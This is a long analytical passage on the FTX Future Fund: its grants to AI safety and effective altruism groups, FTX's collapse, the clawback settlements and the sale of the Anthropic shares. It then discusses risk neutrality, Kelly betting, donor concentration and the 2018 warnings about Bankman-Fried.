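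Artificial intelligence received 76 grants worth about $20 million, less than effective altruism itself ($34 million) or biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). The largest AI grant that Beckstead and colleagues described was $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit. Ought hoped that systems whose reasoning people can follow step by step would be easier to supervise. Cornell University received $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his students to work on alignment theory. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million for work on AI policy and skilled immigration, and a nine-week course in machine learning safety for up to 100 students received up to $490,000. Some grants to individuals were under $50,000. The $20 million, granted in four months, was a large sum compared with Ord's estimate of at most $50 million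 for the whole field in 2020.

Beckstead and colleagues thought regranting was the most promising of the three methods. Most of these grants went to projects they would not otherwise have heard of, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. They admitted it was too early to judge the results. They argued that little money had been wasted because they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. This figure showed that the regrantors mostly agreed with the staff who had picked them.

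The speed caused trouble for applicants whose institutions had rules about donors. In comments on the FTX Future Fund launch post, university administrators, most of them from outside the movement, asked routine questions about the FTX Foundation's address, full name and charitable status. One from the University of California, Irvine, wrote that they could not confirm its tax-exempt status, which state law and university policy required them to check. Another, from UC Santa Cruz, asked for similar details and got downvotes.

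The fund gave more than $160 million in less than nine months, according to TIME. Over $33 million of that went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board; $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he had co-founded; and $1.2 million to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, whose advisory board he chaired.

### Hopes and fears in May 2022

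In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and asked how the movement should change now that Bankman-Fried intended to give almost all of it away. Nine years earlier, MacAskill's first employees at the Centre had worked in the basement of an Oxford estate agent for £15,000 a year.

MacAskill called for "judicious ambition". He thought the movement might fail by doing harm but was perhaps more likely to fail by thinking too small. To spend just a 5% annual return on its donors' assets, it would have to give away about $2 billion a year. He guessed that the Future Fund would give away $300 million in 2022, which was $1.2 billion less than the return on Bankman-Fried's and Wang's assets alone. He therefore thought that saving money mattered less than before and saving time mattered more. A project that could absorb a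 lot of money might be better than a more efficient one that could not, and trying an idea was often better than months of desk research.

He worried mostly about how easy money would affect the people receiving it. He thought extravagance would put off people with strong moral motives, who are more likely to trust someone living on rice and beans than someone flying business class. Applicants might come to believe whatever helped them get grants. Those who were rejected might grow resentful, since the Future Fund had turned down over 95% of applicants in its open call. Mediocre projects might continue when they should close. He also worried that ambitious projects could do serious harm, though he thought people in the movement were generally too cautious.

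He mentioned that funding could fall a lot "especially if FTX crashes", but he expected it to grow. He reasoned that Moskovitz and Tuna might have been a fluke, but a second donor of the same size suggested there would be more. He also estimated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion for about $200 million spent, a return of 150 to 1. This estimate counted the founders' paper wealth as money already raised. It also made FTX an argument for spending more on recruiting people, some of whom then built their plans on grants from FTX.

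MacAskill proposed diversifying funding to counter conformity. He gave the regranting programme as an example, because someone with an unorthodox idea could now approach many people with different views. The programme did spread funding decisions across more people, but all the regrantors' budgets came from FTX money, so a grantee funded by several regrantors still depended on one donor for those grants.

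### From customers' deposits to bankruptcy

FTX could not survive a run because it had let Alameda take customers' deposits. Some customers had wired money to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and FTX's software let Alameda, unlike other customers, run up an enormous negative balance. Alameda spent the money on trading, start-up investments, property and political donations. When crypto prices fell in the spring and summer of 2022 and Alameda's lenders asked for their money back, Alameda repaid them largely with more customer deposits. Prosecutors said that some of the stolen money also went to charity.

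On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet. A large part of the firm's assets was FTT, a token that FTX had created. FTT was valuable only while people trusted FTX, so it would be worth least when Alameda most needed to sell it. Four days later, the head of Binance, a larger exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. The price fell, and customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion from FTX in three days.

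FTX stopped paying withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed that day to buy the company but withdrew the next day after looking at its books. The whole Future Fund team resigned on 10 November. They wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had paid for their grants, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX, Alameda and about 130 affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

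A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The fund's other three named donors, Ellison, Wang and Singh, pleaded guilty and testified against him.

On 12 June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction, finding the evidence robust and the trial fair (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Bankman-Fried had complained that Kaplan kept him from showing the jury that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually get their money back. The judges held that this was no defence. Someone who obtains money by a serious lie commits fraud even if he means to return it, so the crime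 was complete once the customers' money reached Alameda (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*).

The court also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's case summary, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). Kaplan had already refused a new trial in April, which left Bankman-Fried with few options (White, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*). That June he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

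### What happened to the grantees

By November 2022, some grantees had received all their money, some had received part of it, and others had only a promise. Those still waiting for money had often already hired staff, signed leases or left other jobs because of the promise. Those who had received everything did not know whether they could keep it, so a cautious charity would stop spending it.

The projects inside EV had planned their budgets around FTX money, and they shared the risk of any claim for its return. EV's lawyers advised its staff and trustees to say little in public, and for a while EV restricted what they could say. For months, the movement's best-known leaders gave very little explanation to members who wanted one.

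Other funders offered emergency help. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost Future Fund money. Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, offered bridging grants of up to $10,000 to people who could not pay their immediate bills. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments to long-term causes until early 2023, while its staff worked out how much to raise their standards. The fall in Facebook's shares had left Moskovitz with far less to give than a year earlier, so the two largest donors had both lost money in the same year, just as many more applicants needed help.

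Smaller funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants, had limited means to fill the gap. The fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. According to its *April 2023* (2023) report, 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new standard. Even so, it was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,870.53 left, enough for one month. About 45% of its 2022 funding came from Open Philanthropy, so AI safety researchers who turned from the Future Fund to the Long-Term Future Fund still relied in large part on Moskovitz and Tuna.

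The movement as a whole lost less than the headlines suggested. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) put the yearly giving of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy at around $700 million, more than four times what the Future Fund had given in its short life. Most of the money for global health had never depended on FTX. The losses fell mainly on AI safety, biosecurity and the movement's own organisations, and within those on new projects and on individuals who had no other funder. Much larger sums had been expected, but almost none of the $16.5 billion in Todd's table ever reached grantees.

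### How clawback works

In a clawback, a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before the bankruptcy. Without clawbacks, the owners of a failing company could give its assets to friends or favourite causes and leave the creditors with nothing. An estate can bring three main kinds of clawback claim under American law.

| Claim | How far back it reaches | What the estate must show |
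|---|---|---|
| Preference | 90 days, or a year for insiders | The company was insolvent and paid an existing debt, so that one creditor got more than its share |
| Actual fraud | Two years, often four under state law | The company made the payment in order to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors |
| Constructive fraud | Two years, often four under state law | The company was insolvent and got much less than fair value in return |

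The Future Fund had lasted less than nine months, so all its grants fell within two years of the bankruptcy. Many grantees first heard about the 90-day limit and hoped that money they had received before mid-August was safe. But that limit mainly concerns debts, and gifts are more exposed to the other two claims. A constructive fraud claim can succeed even if neither the charity nor the donor meant any harm. Because a company gets nothing of financial value in return for a gift, the estate has to prove little more than that the company was insolvent.

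The law protects a recipient who acted in good faith and gave something of value. This helps a researcher who was paid a fair price for a report, but seldom a charity that accepted a donation. A 1998 law shields many ordinary donations by individuals, up to 15% of a person's yearly income, from claims of constructive fraud, but it does not cover gifts by companies. Sending the money through a foundation first does not make it safe, because an estate can pursue later recipients who gave no value for it. A charity's staff and suppliers can normally keep what it paid them, since they earned it, but the charity may still owe the whole grant even after spending it on salaries.

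Whether it pays also depends on what a lawsuit would cost. Suppose a charity received $1 million, and fighting the claim would cost $300,000 in legal fees with a 20% chance of winning. The expected cost of fighting is

$0.3 million + 0.8 × $1 million = $1.1 million

so it would do better to hand back every dollar. Fighting becomes worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 30%. The estate has to pay lawyers too, which gives it a reason to accept less, especially from a small charity with little left to take. An estate normally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring such claims, so grantees faced uncertainty until November 2024.

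Some AI safety groups planned to return FTX money before the estate claimed it. The Alignment Research Center, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. Soon after the collapse, it said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required, and that it intended to return it. The estate pursued other groups. It sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million the group received between May and September 2022, and it went to court over about $5 million paid to the Center for Applied Rationality and its offshoot Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a conference venue in Berkeley.

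### The Effective Ventures settlements

When FTX failed, EV's British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money. The trustees without ties to FTX set these sums aside. They also asked the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering, which allows someone to deal with money they suspect is criminal without committing an offence. The Charity Commission records that the trustees took independent legal advice and then returned $4,246,503.16 to the FTX estate. At the November 2022 exchange rate, the money set aside was worth about $4.2 million, roughly the amount returned. The Commission took no part in the settlement but concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently.

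EV announced that the British and American charities had together agreed to pay $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In return, the estate gave up its claims against them. The press reported the combined total as $26.8 million. Subtracting the British charity's payment leaves $22.54 million for the American charity.

The total is lower than the $31.8 million that TIME counted for just two EV projects, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. Some of that money may never have arrived, or may have gone straight to the groups that Longview recommended. Either way, EV got no discount. It still had strong reasons to settle, because losing a lawsuit could have hurt all its projects, and a large unresolved claim would have made it much harder to make them independent.

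### The Anthropic shares

The estate's best-known asset also came from Bankman-Fried's interest in AI safety. In spring 2022, Alameda invested $500 million in Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees had founded the year before with an emphasis on safety. Prosecutors traced the money to FTX's customers. At the trial, Kaplan barred the defence from telling the jury how much the shares had since gained in value.

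The estate held just under 8% of Anthropic by early 2024. That March it sold about two thirds of the shares for $884 million, mostly to institutional investors. The largest buyer was a subsidiary of an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund. The estate sold the rest later that spring for about $452 million. The total, about $1.34 billion, was more than two and a half times what Alameda had paid and about fifty times what the estate recovered from EV.

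Partly thanks to such sales, the plan that the bankruptcy court approved in October 2024 promised most customers about 119% of what FTX had owed them. But the plan valued their claims at November 2022 prices, so a customer who had owned one bitcoin got about $20,000 when a bitcoin cost more than $60,000. The profit on the Anthropic shares went to FTX's creditors, and none went to the causes that Bankman-Fried had promised to fund.

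## Was risk underweighted? Expected value, ruin and a shared pool of money

After FTX failed, critics accused Bankman-Fried of taking reckless bets on principle, and many added that he got the principle from effective altruism. A separate complaint was that the movement's charities and grantmakers had come to rely on his fortune without preparing to lose it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a donor can follow a reckless rule that his movement rejects, and relying too heavily on one donor is a mistake even if he is honest and careful.

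### The argument for risk neutrality

Risk neutrality means choosing the option with the highest expected value, however much its outcomes vary. Carl Shulman made an early case for it in 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012), which asks whether a Google engineer should quit to found a company. Among American start-ups with venture capital, founding teams made an average of $9.2 million from their shares, but in two thirds of the companies the founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million. Someone who wants the money for personal use should value this gamble at much less than its average payoff, because a second house would benefit them less than the first. A person with a typical aversion to risk would value it at about the same as a certain $0.9 million.

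An engineer who plans to give the money away has much less reason to discount it, Shulman argued, because a tenth vaccine protects a tenth child. A $1,000 donation is then worth about the same as a one in ten chance of donating $10,000. Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Helping ten people is ten times as good as helping one.
2. When outcomes are uncertain, the right choice is the one with the most expected good.
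3. Ten times as much money helps about ten times as many people.
4. The donor's luck has nothing to do with other donors' luck.
5. A failed bet leaves the world no worse off than if the donor had never had the money.

If all five premises are true, a donor should maximise expected money. Philosophers dispute the premise about expected good. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* describes recent work arguing that a rational and moral person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. The premises about money, luck and failure are factual, and whether they hold depends largely on how big the donor is. Shulman recognised part of this when he limited his argument to donations that were not huge relative to the cause, because a donor who uses up the best opportunities has to fund worse ones. Unlike an engineer's savings, Bankman-Fried's billions were too large to meet that condition.

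### What Bankman-Fried said

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a strict utilitarian, who cares only about total happiness, should be risk neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022).

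Bankman-Fried first checked that the second Earth would add as much value as the first, since people from the first might have settled it anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know the odds. Setting those doubts aside, he accepted the game. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

The game is about value itself, so Bankman-Fried's answer commits him to maximising expected good but not to any view about money. He gave his view about money in April 2022 to Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours. He thought donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it, so an altruist should try to "hit home runs" (80,000 Hours, 2022). Wiblin said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for personal gain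 but "not so crazy" for an altruist, who should be far more open to such gambles, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

He gave the founding of FTX as an example. He had put its chance of any success at 20%, and he was the most optimistic person at the company. But the biggest exchanges earned billions of dollars a year, so he thought it was worth trying. The downside was limited, because Alameda was already profitable and could have carried on if FTX had found no customers. He also told Wiblin there was a less than 10% chance that he would end up giving away under $1 billion. To a listener, he would have sounded very willing to take risks, but not as if he thought he was close to ruin.

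Two investment managers, Haghani and White (2022), thought the attitude to risk that Sam Bankman-Fried described might explain his career better than anything else. They wrote in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* that they had never met anyone whose important financial decisions showed anything close to zero aversion to risk. Other explanations fit too. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a later forum post about sudden wealth, thought his crimes looked more like poor impulse control than calculation. Bankman-Fried's public statements show that he held the reckless principle, but they can't show how far it drove him. He also didn't mention in them that customers' deposits were part of what he was betting.

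### Ten bets at 51%

Suppose a donor stakes everything on a 51% chance of doubling it, ten times in a row. Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after ten bets it is

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

times the starting amount. The chance of winning all ten, which is the only way to have anything left, is

0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12%. In that case the donor has 1,024 times the original fortune. Expected wealth has risen by 22%, but 99.88% of the time the donor has nothing.

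Repeatedly betting everything can still be the right choice in some situations. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* describes a village where all 1,024 residents have a parasitic worm. A visitor has one gold coin, which pays to cure one resident picked at random. Spending it gives each resident a 1 in 1,024 chance of a cure. If the visitor instead bets everything double-or-nothing ten times, with a 51% chance of winning each bet, there is a 1 in 840 chance of ending up with enough to cure everyone. The residents should prefer the gamble, because the last cure does as much good as the first and costs the same. The post adds that most causes are not like this, since a second $100 million of AI safety research achieves much less than the first.

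Gamblers who want their money to grow over many bets use the Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. It picks the share of wealth f that maximises the average growth rate per bet:

g(f) = 0.51 × ln(1 + f) + 0.49 × ln(1 − f)

For an even-money bet, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 0.51 − 0.49 = 2% of the gambler's wealth. At that stake, wealth grows by about 0.02% per bet and typically takes around 3,500 bets to double. At double the Kelly stake, 4%, growth falls to about zero, and above that the gambler's wealth tends to shrink. Staking everything on every bet makes ruin certain if the game goes on forever.

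The Kelly rule does not settle what an altruist should want because, as *On Kelly and altruism* argues, it is not about maximising a utility function. In the long run, someone who follows Kelly will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed share. Gamblers who stake everything each round still have higher average wealth, because about one in 840 of them is a thousand times richer after ten rounds. Someone who values the thousandth Earth as much as the first can understand all this and keep staking everything.

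Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly rule. Elm Wealth (2022), Haghani and White's firm, reproduced a Twitter thread from December 2020 in which he considered a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly rule, someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000. He wrote that he would stake more like $50,000 because his utility was "closer to linear". Someone with linear utility, who values every dollar equally, would stake the whole $100,000. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 0 for that person and 1 for someone who follows Kelly. Staking half implies a coefficient of about 0.76, so in this example he was closer to Kelly than to risk neutrality, though he would still have had a 90% chance of losing half his money.

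### Why a donor's size matters

Even slightly diminishing returns rule out the 51% bet. Tomasik (2013), a writer on reducing suffering, guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, because finding and vetting hundreds of excellent charities is hard. If returns diminish at a steady rate between those two sums, doubling the money multiplies the good it does by about 1.77 to 1.87. Double or nothing is worth taking only if the chance of winning is at least 54% to 56%.

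How much risk a donor should take also depends on what other donors have. In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013), Paul Christiano argued that even one small donor among many should consider how quickly returns diminish for the whole pool of money behind a cause. When markets fall, other donors usually lose money too, so charities are short just when the small donor has least to give. He still favoured risky investments for most altruists, because shares had returned so much more than safer assets and other donors seemed too cautious. But he thought that donors to causes with few other donors should probably follow something like the Kelly rule. AI safety and pandemic prevention, which Bankman-Fried wanted to fund, had very few donors.

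The effect of size is easy to calculate if the good done grows with the logarithm of the pool, so that each doubling of the pool adds the same amount. Christiano thought this fairly cautious for altruistic projects, which may have flatter returns. A donor with a share s of the pool should accept double or nothing if the chance of winning, p, satisfies

p × ln(1 + s) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s) ≥ 0

A donor with 1% of the pool needs about a 50.3% chance of winning to justify the bet, which is very close to risk neutral. A donor with a third of the pool needs 58.5%. Todd estimated in 2021 that the FTX founders held 36% of the money committed to the movement, and a donor with that share needs 59%. For a donor with a third of the pool, accepting the bet at 51% would be as bad as losing about 5% of the whole pool for certain.

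This figure applies to a bet that is independent of other donors' bets. If another donor who also holds a third of the pool has already staked everything on the same coin, the required chance of winning rises to about 76%, because losing would leave only a third of the pool. Nobody deliberately linked the two largest fortunes, but both came from technology and both shrank in 2022.

The same model can be applied to a choice that 80,000 Hours put to its listeners. The written introduction to the April 2022 interview said that a donor should prefer a 10% chance of giving $15 billion to giving $1 billion for certain, and called this approach "totally rational". Two weeks after the bankruptcy, *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (Wiblin, 2022) described that wording as somewhere between an oversimplification and an error. Wiblin leaned towards the certain $1 billion,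 because $15 billion would at least double the money in the causes Bankman-Fried cared about most, and perhaps increase it fivefold. With logarithmic returns, the gamble is better only if other donors have more than about $11.5 billion. Wiblin's range implies that they had between $3.75 billion and $15 billion, so either option could be better under this model.

A commenter, Misha Yagudin, thought the gamble was probably still right. The certain $1 billion is better only if the extra $15 billion would cut the value of the marginal dollar to very roughly a third, and he expected donors to find large projects before the value fell that far. Wiblin agreed that there was a plausible case for either choice. Reasonable people can disagree about a 10% chance of 15 times the money, which is a much better offer than a coin that wins 51% of the time.

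### When failure costs other people money

The analysis so far has assumed that the worst outcome is a donor with nothing left to give. Wiblin pointed out that a failed bet can end far below zero, because people have by then built organisations and careers around the money, and their work is left half finished. A scandal may also put off new donors and take up the time of organisations that the donor never funded. The table extends the logarithmic model by assuming that the donor's ruin also destroys some of the money other donors would have given, and shows the lowest chance of winning at which double or nothing is worth taking.

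| Donor's share of the pool | Ruin costs other donors nothing | Ruin destroys 1% of their money | Ruin destroys 10% of their money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 54.8% | 68.9% |
| One third | 58.5% | 59.1% | 64.0% |
| One half | 63.1% | 63.4% | 66.3% |

A small donor is nearly risk neutral only if their failure hurts nobody else. Someone with 1% of the pool who doubles their money adds only 1% to it, so a scandal that costs the other donors 10% outweighs almost any chance of success. A small donor is less likely to cause that much damage, but a small organisation that uses the movement's name could. The model also leaves out everyone outside the pool, and counting FTX customers' losses would make the gamble look much worse.

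### Did the movement's ideas encourage him?

Freethought Blogs' *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quotes 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum to show that near risk neutrality was a common view in the movement, though the Forum's version allowed for some diminishing returns. In 2021 Caroline Ellison, who later ran Alameda, wrote on her blog that most people avoid double-or-nothing bets because they don't want to lose all their money, and called those people "lame and not EAs". Her tone was joking, but the joke depends on readers recognising the attitude. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* reports a wider complaint from the writer Vipul Naik that the movement pressed young people too hard to take risks such as founding companies. Constantin did not want to give up calculated risks or big ambitions because of one disaster.

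One reader asked Wiblin how he could call risk neutrality about money "severely misguided" after publishing the opposite. Wiblin answered that he had always thought risk neutrality made no sense for very large sums, and that by "totally rational" he had meant reasoning by expected value. Colleagues rarely checked the substance of these episode descriptions. He had been writing for listeners, more than 99.9% of whom were not dealing with billions of dollars. The advice was roughly right for them, provided they weren't all taking the same risk. He regretted leaving out that condition. But the episode presented his guest as a model, and his guest was one of the few people for whom the advice was wrong.

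The movement's writers had also published the objections. Shulman stated his condition about size in 2012, and Christiano and Tomasik wrote about diminishing returns and correlated donors in 2013. 80,000 Hours published an article in 2018 on how people trying to do good accidentally make things worse. The current version of its *Be more ambitious* tells readers to rule out paths that could do serious harm before aiming high. It says that giving up a guaranteed $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion is not obviously a good idea. That is too mild, because both options have an expected value of $2 billion, so anyone even slightly averse to risk should refuse the trade.

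The most direct warning came from Karnofsky (2022), *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, published on 2 September, ten weeks before the bankruptcy. Karnofsky argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. He said effective altruists were trying to maximise "good", which they disagreed about and could not define or measure. He imagined a community in which 80% of the utilitarians thought their theory supported honesty and 20% thought it did not. The minority would be enough to make the community unusually dishonest, and since honesty is most beneficial where it is common, some of the majority might then change their minds.

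Karnofsky then reassured readers that most effective altruists were reasonable people with mixed values, who took ordinary jobs at unusual organisations and otherwise behaved much as they would have anyway. He credited this to their good judgement and feared that it might not last as the movement grew. One commenter replied that the stronger pull was towards moderation, because people want to be liked and to lead normal lives. That may be true of most members, but Karnofsky was worried about the exceptions, and one such person was enough to cause harm. After FTX failed, he said he would now make that part of the essay less reassuring.

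Among critics outside the movement's leadership, Dylan Matthews of Vox went further. He blamed "utilitarianism free from any guardrails" and thought it increasingly likely that Bankman-Fried had acted as he did because he believed in effective altruism. In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, Chappell (2022) agreed that the movement needed more respect for established ways of running institutions. But he did not blame philosophy, because it does not call for putting one person in charge with no checks. A commenter on his post added that a utilitarian should expect a massive fraud to be discovered and ruin the causes it was meant to help, so committing one is bad utilitarianism.

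Fraud does not follow from risk neutrality, which is a rule for choosing between gambles and gives nobody the right to stake other people's money. A utilitarian also has to count what the customers lose. But this defence makes honesty depend on a calculation. After FTX collapsed, some forum members argued that anyone who expects AI to transform the world within a few decades should see less chance of being caught before then. Others answered that the more valuable the future is, the more a reputation for honesty is worth to people trying to protect it. The second group had the better argument, but a person tempted by billions of dollars is badly placed to judge that. The movement can fairly be blamed for making huge gambles sound admirable, but blaming it for the fraud would require evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried stole because of its ideas, and his statements about risk do not show that.

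### Relying on a gambler

Cremer, who had earlier criticised the movement for selecting people who thought alike, returned to the subject of risk in a January 2023 essay for Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, which Milan Griffes (2023) posted on the EA Forum. She did not treat utilitarianism or concern for the far future as the main cause of what Bankman-Fried did. Like Karnofsky, she thought optimising was dangerous when people may be wrong about what is good. The harder they optimise, the more harm a small error in how they measure it can do.

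She accused the movement of failing to apply its own methods to itself. People who made it "their obsession to think about tail risks" had been "sharing a bed with a gambler". She recalled spending Halloween 2022 with some effective altruists when one of them said the best costume would be a crypto crash, and everyone laughed. Cowen similarly argued that the Future Fund's staff studied threats to humanity's existence but hardly saw the threat to the existence of the fund itself.

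Jan Kulveit, a forum member, replied that finding things out takes a lot of effort and that it makes sense to ignore most information. Sequoia Capital, SoftBank and the Singaporean state investor Temasek had invested large sums in FTX and missed the problem, so he saw no reason to expect better from people whose expertise was in giving money away. Griffes countered that the investors had been rushing to close deals, while effective altruists had known FTX's founders for years.

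That exchange is about whether anyone could have spotted the fraud, but Cremer's charge doesn't depend on that. To plan for the loss of a donor, the movement's leaders only needed to know that young companies can fail. They knew this, since Todd and MacAskill had both written about the possibility of an FTX crash. Yet MacAskill still advised the movement to spend more freely, and many grantees planned as though the money were certain.

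Accepting the money was reasonable, because a charity that refused every donor who might fail would have no donors. Reserves would have offered only partial protection, since the estate could also claim grants that a charity had saved. But organisations could have hired more slowly and kept a second funder for essential work, and other donors could have held safer investments to balance the pool. The charge that risk was underweighted is stronger than the other two, because it does not depend on anyone's motives and the warnings were in print before the collapse.

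The risk of many charities relying on the same donor is easy to miss if you look only at expected value. Suppose fifty charities each get half their income from a donor who has a 10% chance of failing in any year. Each charity's expected loss is 5% of its income a year, whether or not they share a donor. If each has a different donor and the donors fail independently, about five charities a year lose half their income, and the others can hire some of their staff. If they share one donor, there is a 10% chance each year that all fifty lose half their income at once.

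## Who was warned about Bankman-Fried, and what the inquiries found

In 2018, people who had worked with Bankman-Fried complained about his conduct to several of the movement's leaders, giving them specific reasons to be wary of him. There is still disagreement over what the complainants said and what the leaders should have concluded from their complaints.

The leaders also knew Bankman-Fried much better than they knew most donors. According to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, an anonymous forum post from July 2024, his gifts made up at least a tenth of what 80,000 Hours had raised by the end of 2016. He then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for about two months as director of development, just before founding Alameda, and he sat on the board of the centre's American arm until 2019.

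### The split at Alameda

In early 2018 Alameda was trading so fast that it lost track of its money. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that the staff did not know how much the firm had and kept no clear record of its trades. Bankman-Fried wanted to trade even more, and he treated the firm's trading capital and operating funds as one pool.

That April, Mac Aulay and the rest of the management team called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive and said they would leave if he refused. He sat in silence, walked out, and came back the next day to say he was staying. All four other managers resigned. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on her job, had to leave the country.

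TIME obtained the document the managers had prepared for the meeting, in which they accused Bankman-Fried of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They did not trust him to meet investors alone, and they wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Early executives also believed that he had agreed to hold 40% of the firm and had then registered himself as its only owner, and three former employees said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. The managers wrote the document more than four years before FTX failed, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. That makes it the best evidence in the affair, although it presents only one side's case in a fight for control of the company.

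Some later accounts trace the split to $4 million that Alameda had misplaced and Bankman-Fried would not disclose to investors. One of the people who resigned disputed this in the comments on *Personal reflections on FTX*, an April 2024 post by MacAskill, after checking the meeting's agenda and finding no mention of the money. Another commenter mentioned an allegation that Bankman-Fried had promised Mac Aulay not to leave a trading program running unattended, then did it anyway. If true, this is more worrying than the lost money, because a start-up can lose money through disorder alone.

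### What the leaders heard

TIME published its investigation in March 2023. Four months earlier, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) had reported some of the same material and disclosed that Bankman-Fried was a Semafor investor. Most of TIME's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers or did not want to be drawn into the criminal case. The evidence for the claims about the movement's leaders therefore varies widely in quality.

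| Claim | Reported by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was dishonest | TIME | Four unnamed people who knew of the conversations |
| MacAskill dismissed a colleague's worries about his trustworthiness as "rumor" | TIME | Emails among leaders, which TIME read |
| MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in late 2018 | TIME | Bouscal, by name, who was with Mac Aulay during the phone call |
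| The Centre's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 and took no action | Semafor | One unnamed person |
| The Centre investigated its links with Alameda in 2019, with MacAskill doing part of the work | TIME | One unnamed person whom the investigators had contacted |

Mac Aulay said little in public, but she wrote on Twitter that she had resigned "in part due to concerns over risk management and business ethics". MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's questions while an inquiry was under way, and Karnofsky did not reply.

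Ben West, who had left his own company to join Alameda and quit after about three months, responded to TIME's story in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*. He thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings and played video games during them, and he recalled that Alameda made less money in his time there than it would have by buying and holding bitcoin. But parts of the story did not match his experience. One of TIME's sources described Bankman-Fried threatening to destroy a critic, whereas West had openly advised job candidates not to join the firm, with no consequences that he knew of, and his severance agreement did not stop him from criticising it. Alameda also paid him the value of his shares in cash, though he had left before signing anything about them and it could probably have paid him nothing. He agreed with Bouscal that the accounting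 was bad, and thought he should have expected it to stay bad as the firm grew.

MacAskill wrote 18 months after the collapse that he had heard about the dispute only afterwards, mostly from people who had left or reduced their investment. They described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and always wanting to double down. MacAskill concluded that Alameda was a folly and would fail. He asked the investor most closely involved whether Bankman-Fried should leave the Centre's board, and the investor saw no need. On the alleged threat, he said in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024) that he had since contacted the other person. That person agreed the conversation was heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate, and he remembered it as being about something else.

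The two accounts conflict in places. TIME's sources said that the first warnings came in the weeks before the April confrontation, and that Mac Aulay had specifically raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's honesty and his relationships with subordinates. The complaints MacAskill lists are about competence and appetite for risk. As the anonymous post observes, he has not denied hearing concerns about ethics, and a plain answer on that point would help most. Several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment read a draft of his summary and told him it was accurate. That supports what he included but doesn't show whether he left anything out.

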